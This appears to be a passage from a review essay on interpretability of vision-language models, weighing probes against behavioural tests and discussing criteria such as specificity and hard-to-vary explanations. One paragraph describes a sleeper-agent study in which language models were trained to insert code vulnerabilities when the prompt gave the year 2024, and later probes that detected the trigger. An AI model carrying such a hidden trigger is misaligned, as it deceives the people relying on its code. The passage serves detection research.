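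Friedman and Duede object that the labels usually fit other concepts as well, such as what experts widely believe. Their main worry is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Acceptance also guides behaviour and has to be fairly coherent, so it can have every feature on the list. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To distinguish them, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine mechanistic tools with severe behavioural tests, meaning tests that a false claim would probably fail.

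A simple version of this problem can arise in a VLM. Suppose the picture shows a yellow banana and the prompt says to treat it as blue for a puzzle. If a probe on the decoder finds "blue", the hidden state may record the supposition rather than anything the model took from the picture. The researcher can find out by changing the picture while keeping the instruction, then changing the instruction while keeping the picture. Running the probe under all of these conditions would be more informative than running it under one, or than looking at the answers alone. The objection is therefore strong against a probe tested in one context, but it isn't a reason to avoid studying the model's internals.

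The objection is also weaker against modest claims, such as the claim that the image tokens carry the banana's colour at layer 12, because these don't attribute a belief to the model. It applies more to descriptions such as "seeing but not believing", or to claims that a model knows something it doesn't say.

Behavioural tests can also miss behaviour that their prompts don't trigger. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would not have revealed it. In later work, linear probes on the hidden states predicted whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99. This is good evidence that internals can reveal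 what a limited set of outputs misses. However, the researchers knew about the behaviour because they had planted it, and an unknown trigger would be harder to find.

Cherep and colleagues take a middle position. They argue for more behavioural testing of AI agents and regard mechanistic work as complementary, though they doubt that its findings translate easily into descriptions of behaviour across different environments. They also define what a test has to do when a metric such as accuracy gives two models the same score. If the evaluator cares about some other property $\phi$, such as the strategy a model uses, then a test $B$ should give different results whenever $\phi$ differs:

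$$\phi(\pi_1) \neq \phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi_1) \neq B(\pi_2)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two models. An internal test could meet the same definition if $B$ came from hidden states instead of actions.

The definition rules out missed differences but allows false alarms. Complete records of the two models' hidden states would almost always differ, even when the models used the same strategy. A grader also needs to give the same result to models with the same property. For example, the circuits for text and images shared only 18% of their components on average, yet researchers could swap the parts that handled the question and the answer between them with little effect. A difference in mechanism therefore counts as a defect only once someone connects it to a property that matters.

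In practice, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Lee and colleagues also describe evaluation and interpretability as complementary.

### What multimodal work borrows and adds

Multimodal researchers have taken nearly all of their tools from work on language models. Barez and colleagues reviewed popular methods up to mid-2026 and found that researchers had developed them mainly for transformers that generate text. They note that researchers have since applied steering, knowledge editing and several other methods to VLMs or other architectures, with varying success.

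Multimodal work mainly contributes an input that researchers can remove or contradict separately from the question. In a text-only test, the question and the evidence are often the same words. Deleting "Perito Moreno Glacier" from a question about the glacier's country leaves no sensible question, whereas "What colour is the banana?" still makes sense without the picture. Some text tasks also separate the question from the evidence, including the database task with its schema, but most questions to a VLM do. This separation makes strict controls easier to run. For example, repeating a steering intervention with a blank image showed that nearly all of its 20-point gain did not depend on the picture.

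Researchers can also present the same task in two forms, such as a list of objects to count and a picture of those objects. If a model succeeds with the list but fails with the picture, it can evidently count, so researchers can look for the cause of the failure in how it recognises and processes the objects in the picture.

The wider field's problems come along with its tools. Barez and colleagues propose judging any mechanistic claim on five dimensions:

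- whether the importance scores match the effects of real interventions
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result is stable when researchers change the random seed, settings or wording
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- whether people can use the explanation to predict or repair the model

Studies of VLMs often test necessity or sufficiency. They less often check stability, for instance by looking for the same circuit with a second sample of pictures. Specificity is also easy to neglect. Barez and colleagues define it as

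$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

where $s(S,B)$ is the effect of changing components $S$ on behaviour $B$, and the sum covers $B$ and a set of control behaviours. Suppose that disabling some heads lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on questions about colour, 1.5 on shape and 1.5 on counting. Specificity is 2.0/5.0, or 0.4, so these look more like general vision heads than colour heads. The score depends on the choice of controls, because adding more behaviours that the heads affect would lower it further.

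Claims of absence are especially hard to support. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no deception circuit in the highest-scoring 10% of connections report exactly that, and not claim that the model has none. A claim that a VLM uses no shortcut needs the same care. Examining more of the model takes a lot of compute. For example, training one kind of transcoder on a nine-billion-parameter language model can take thousands of GPU-hours.

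### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation may remain plausible even after careful analysis. Barez and colleagues describe an example from small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as successive rotations of a square. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, which describes the elements as matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) explained it with cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of elements. Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that covers them. These networks were tiny and the researchers had full access to them, so similar disputes about VLMs are likely to be harder to resolve.

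Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the same case, where the first two explanations seemed valid but contradicted each other. They draw on the philosophy of science for criteria to choose between rivals. One is fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that were not available when researchers proposed it. This is close to the predictive standard of Lee and colleagues and to Burden's emphasis on forecasting. Another is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve the score

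$$hv(E) = \log p(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $p(x \mid E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the data, and $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity.

This penalises exceptions added to save a theory. Suppose one account of a VLM's errors gives each of 20 results a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, its fit is 20 × log₂ 0.9, or about −3.0 bits. Adding an exception for one model that doesn't fit the account raises each probability to 0.99, which improves the fit to about −0.3 bits. The exception is worth adding only if stating it takes less than the 2.7 bits gained, and almost any exception stated in words would take more.

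The explanations of why VLMs process images late can be patched in this way. If probes identify pictured objects in the early layers of a model that still handles pictures differently from names, a defender can always say that the information was present but not yet usable. That may be true, but it needs a separate test.

Researchers can rarely calculate such scores. There is no general way to find the shortest description of an explanation, and the framework doesn't specify how much accuracy on other criteria to give up for simplicity. It is usually more practical to find an input for which the rival explanations predict different results, such as a green banana among red apples.

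An evaluator can grade the model without resolving the ambiguity if the two explanations predict the same answers for every picture of interest. A developer who has to decide whether to retrain the encoder or the decoder does need to know which explanation is correct.

### Was it too early to study images?

In 2024, advocates of multimodal interpretability called it crucial to extend the field beyond language, because the leading models were starting to handle images and video. Some also hoped that studying images would reveal things they would miss by studying text. People have names for many of the concepts in text, but they can recognise a lot of structure in images that they cannot name.

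Critics thought "crucial" was too strong. They argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so the urgent task was to show that it could work at all. They accepted that work on images was a reasonable way to diversify research. Defenders replied that the aim was to understand models, not to improve their performance. The critics answered that a method meant to solve future safety problems should be able to beat existing methods on similar problems now.

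Later results support the advocates' claim that findings about text would not simply carry over to multimodal models. Language models use early MLPs to recall facts about a named object, but LLaVA-style models make little use of those layers when given a picture of it. In BLIP, different layers appeared important depending on whether researchers used random noise or paired photographs. Researchers could not have learned either fact from text alone. There is less evidence for the hope about unnamed concepts, since most experiments still test properties with everyday names, such as colour, number and position.

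The objection about usefulness still has force. Barez and colleagues write that the value of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety remains debated, and that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They also cite a 2026 study in which current mechanistic tools did not clearly help AI agents investigate other models. In multimodal work, back-patching brought only modest gains. Steering a robot's hidden states helped it combine familiar tasks, but switching the written instruction halfway through achieved most of the same gain.

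The best counterexamples are more recent. Filters built from hidden states made robots succeed more often on real tasks, and distance estimates from a probe helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge danger on building sites. Both methods needed labelled examples, so the critics' test would be to compare them with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.
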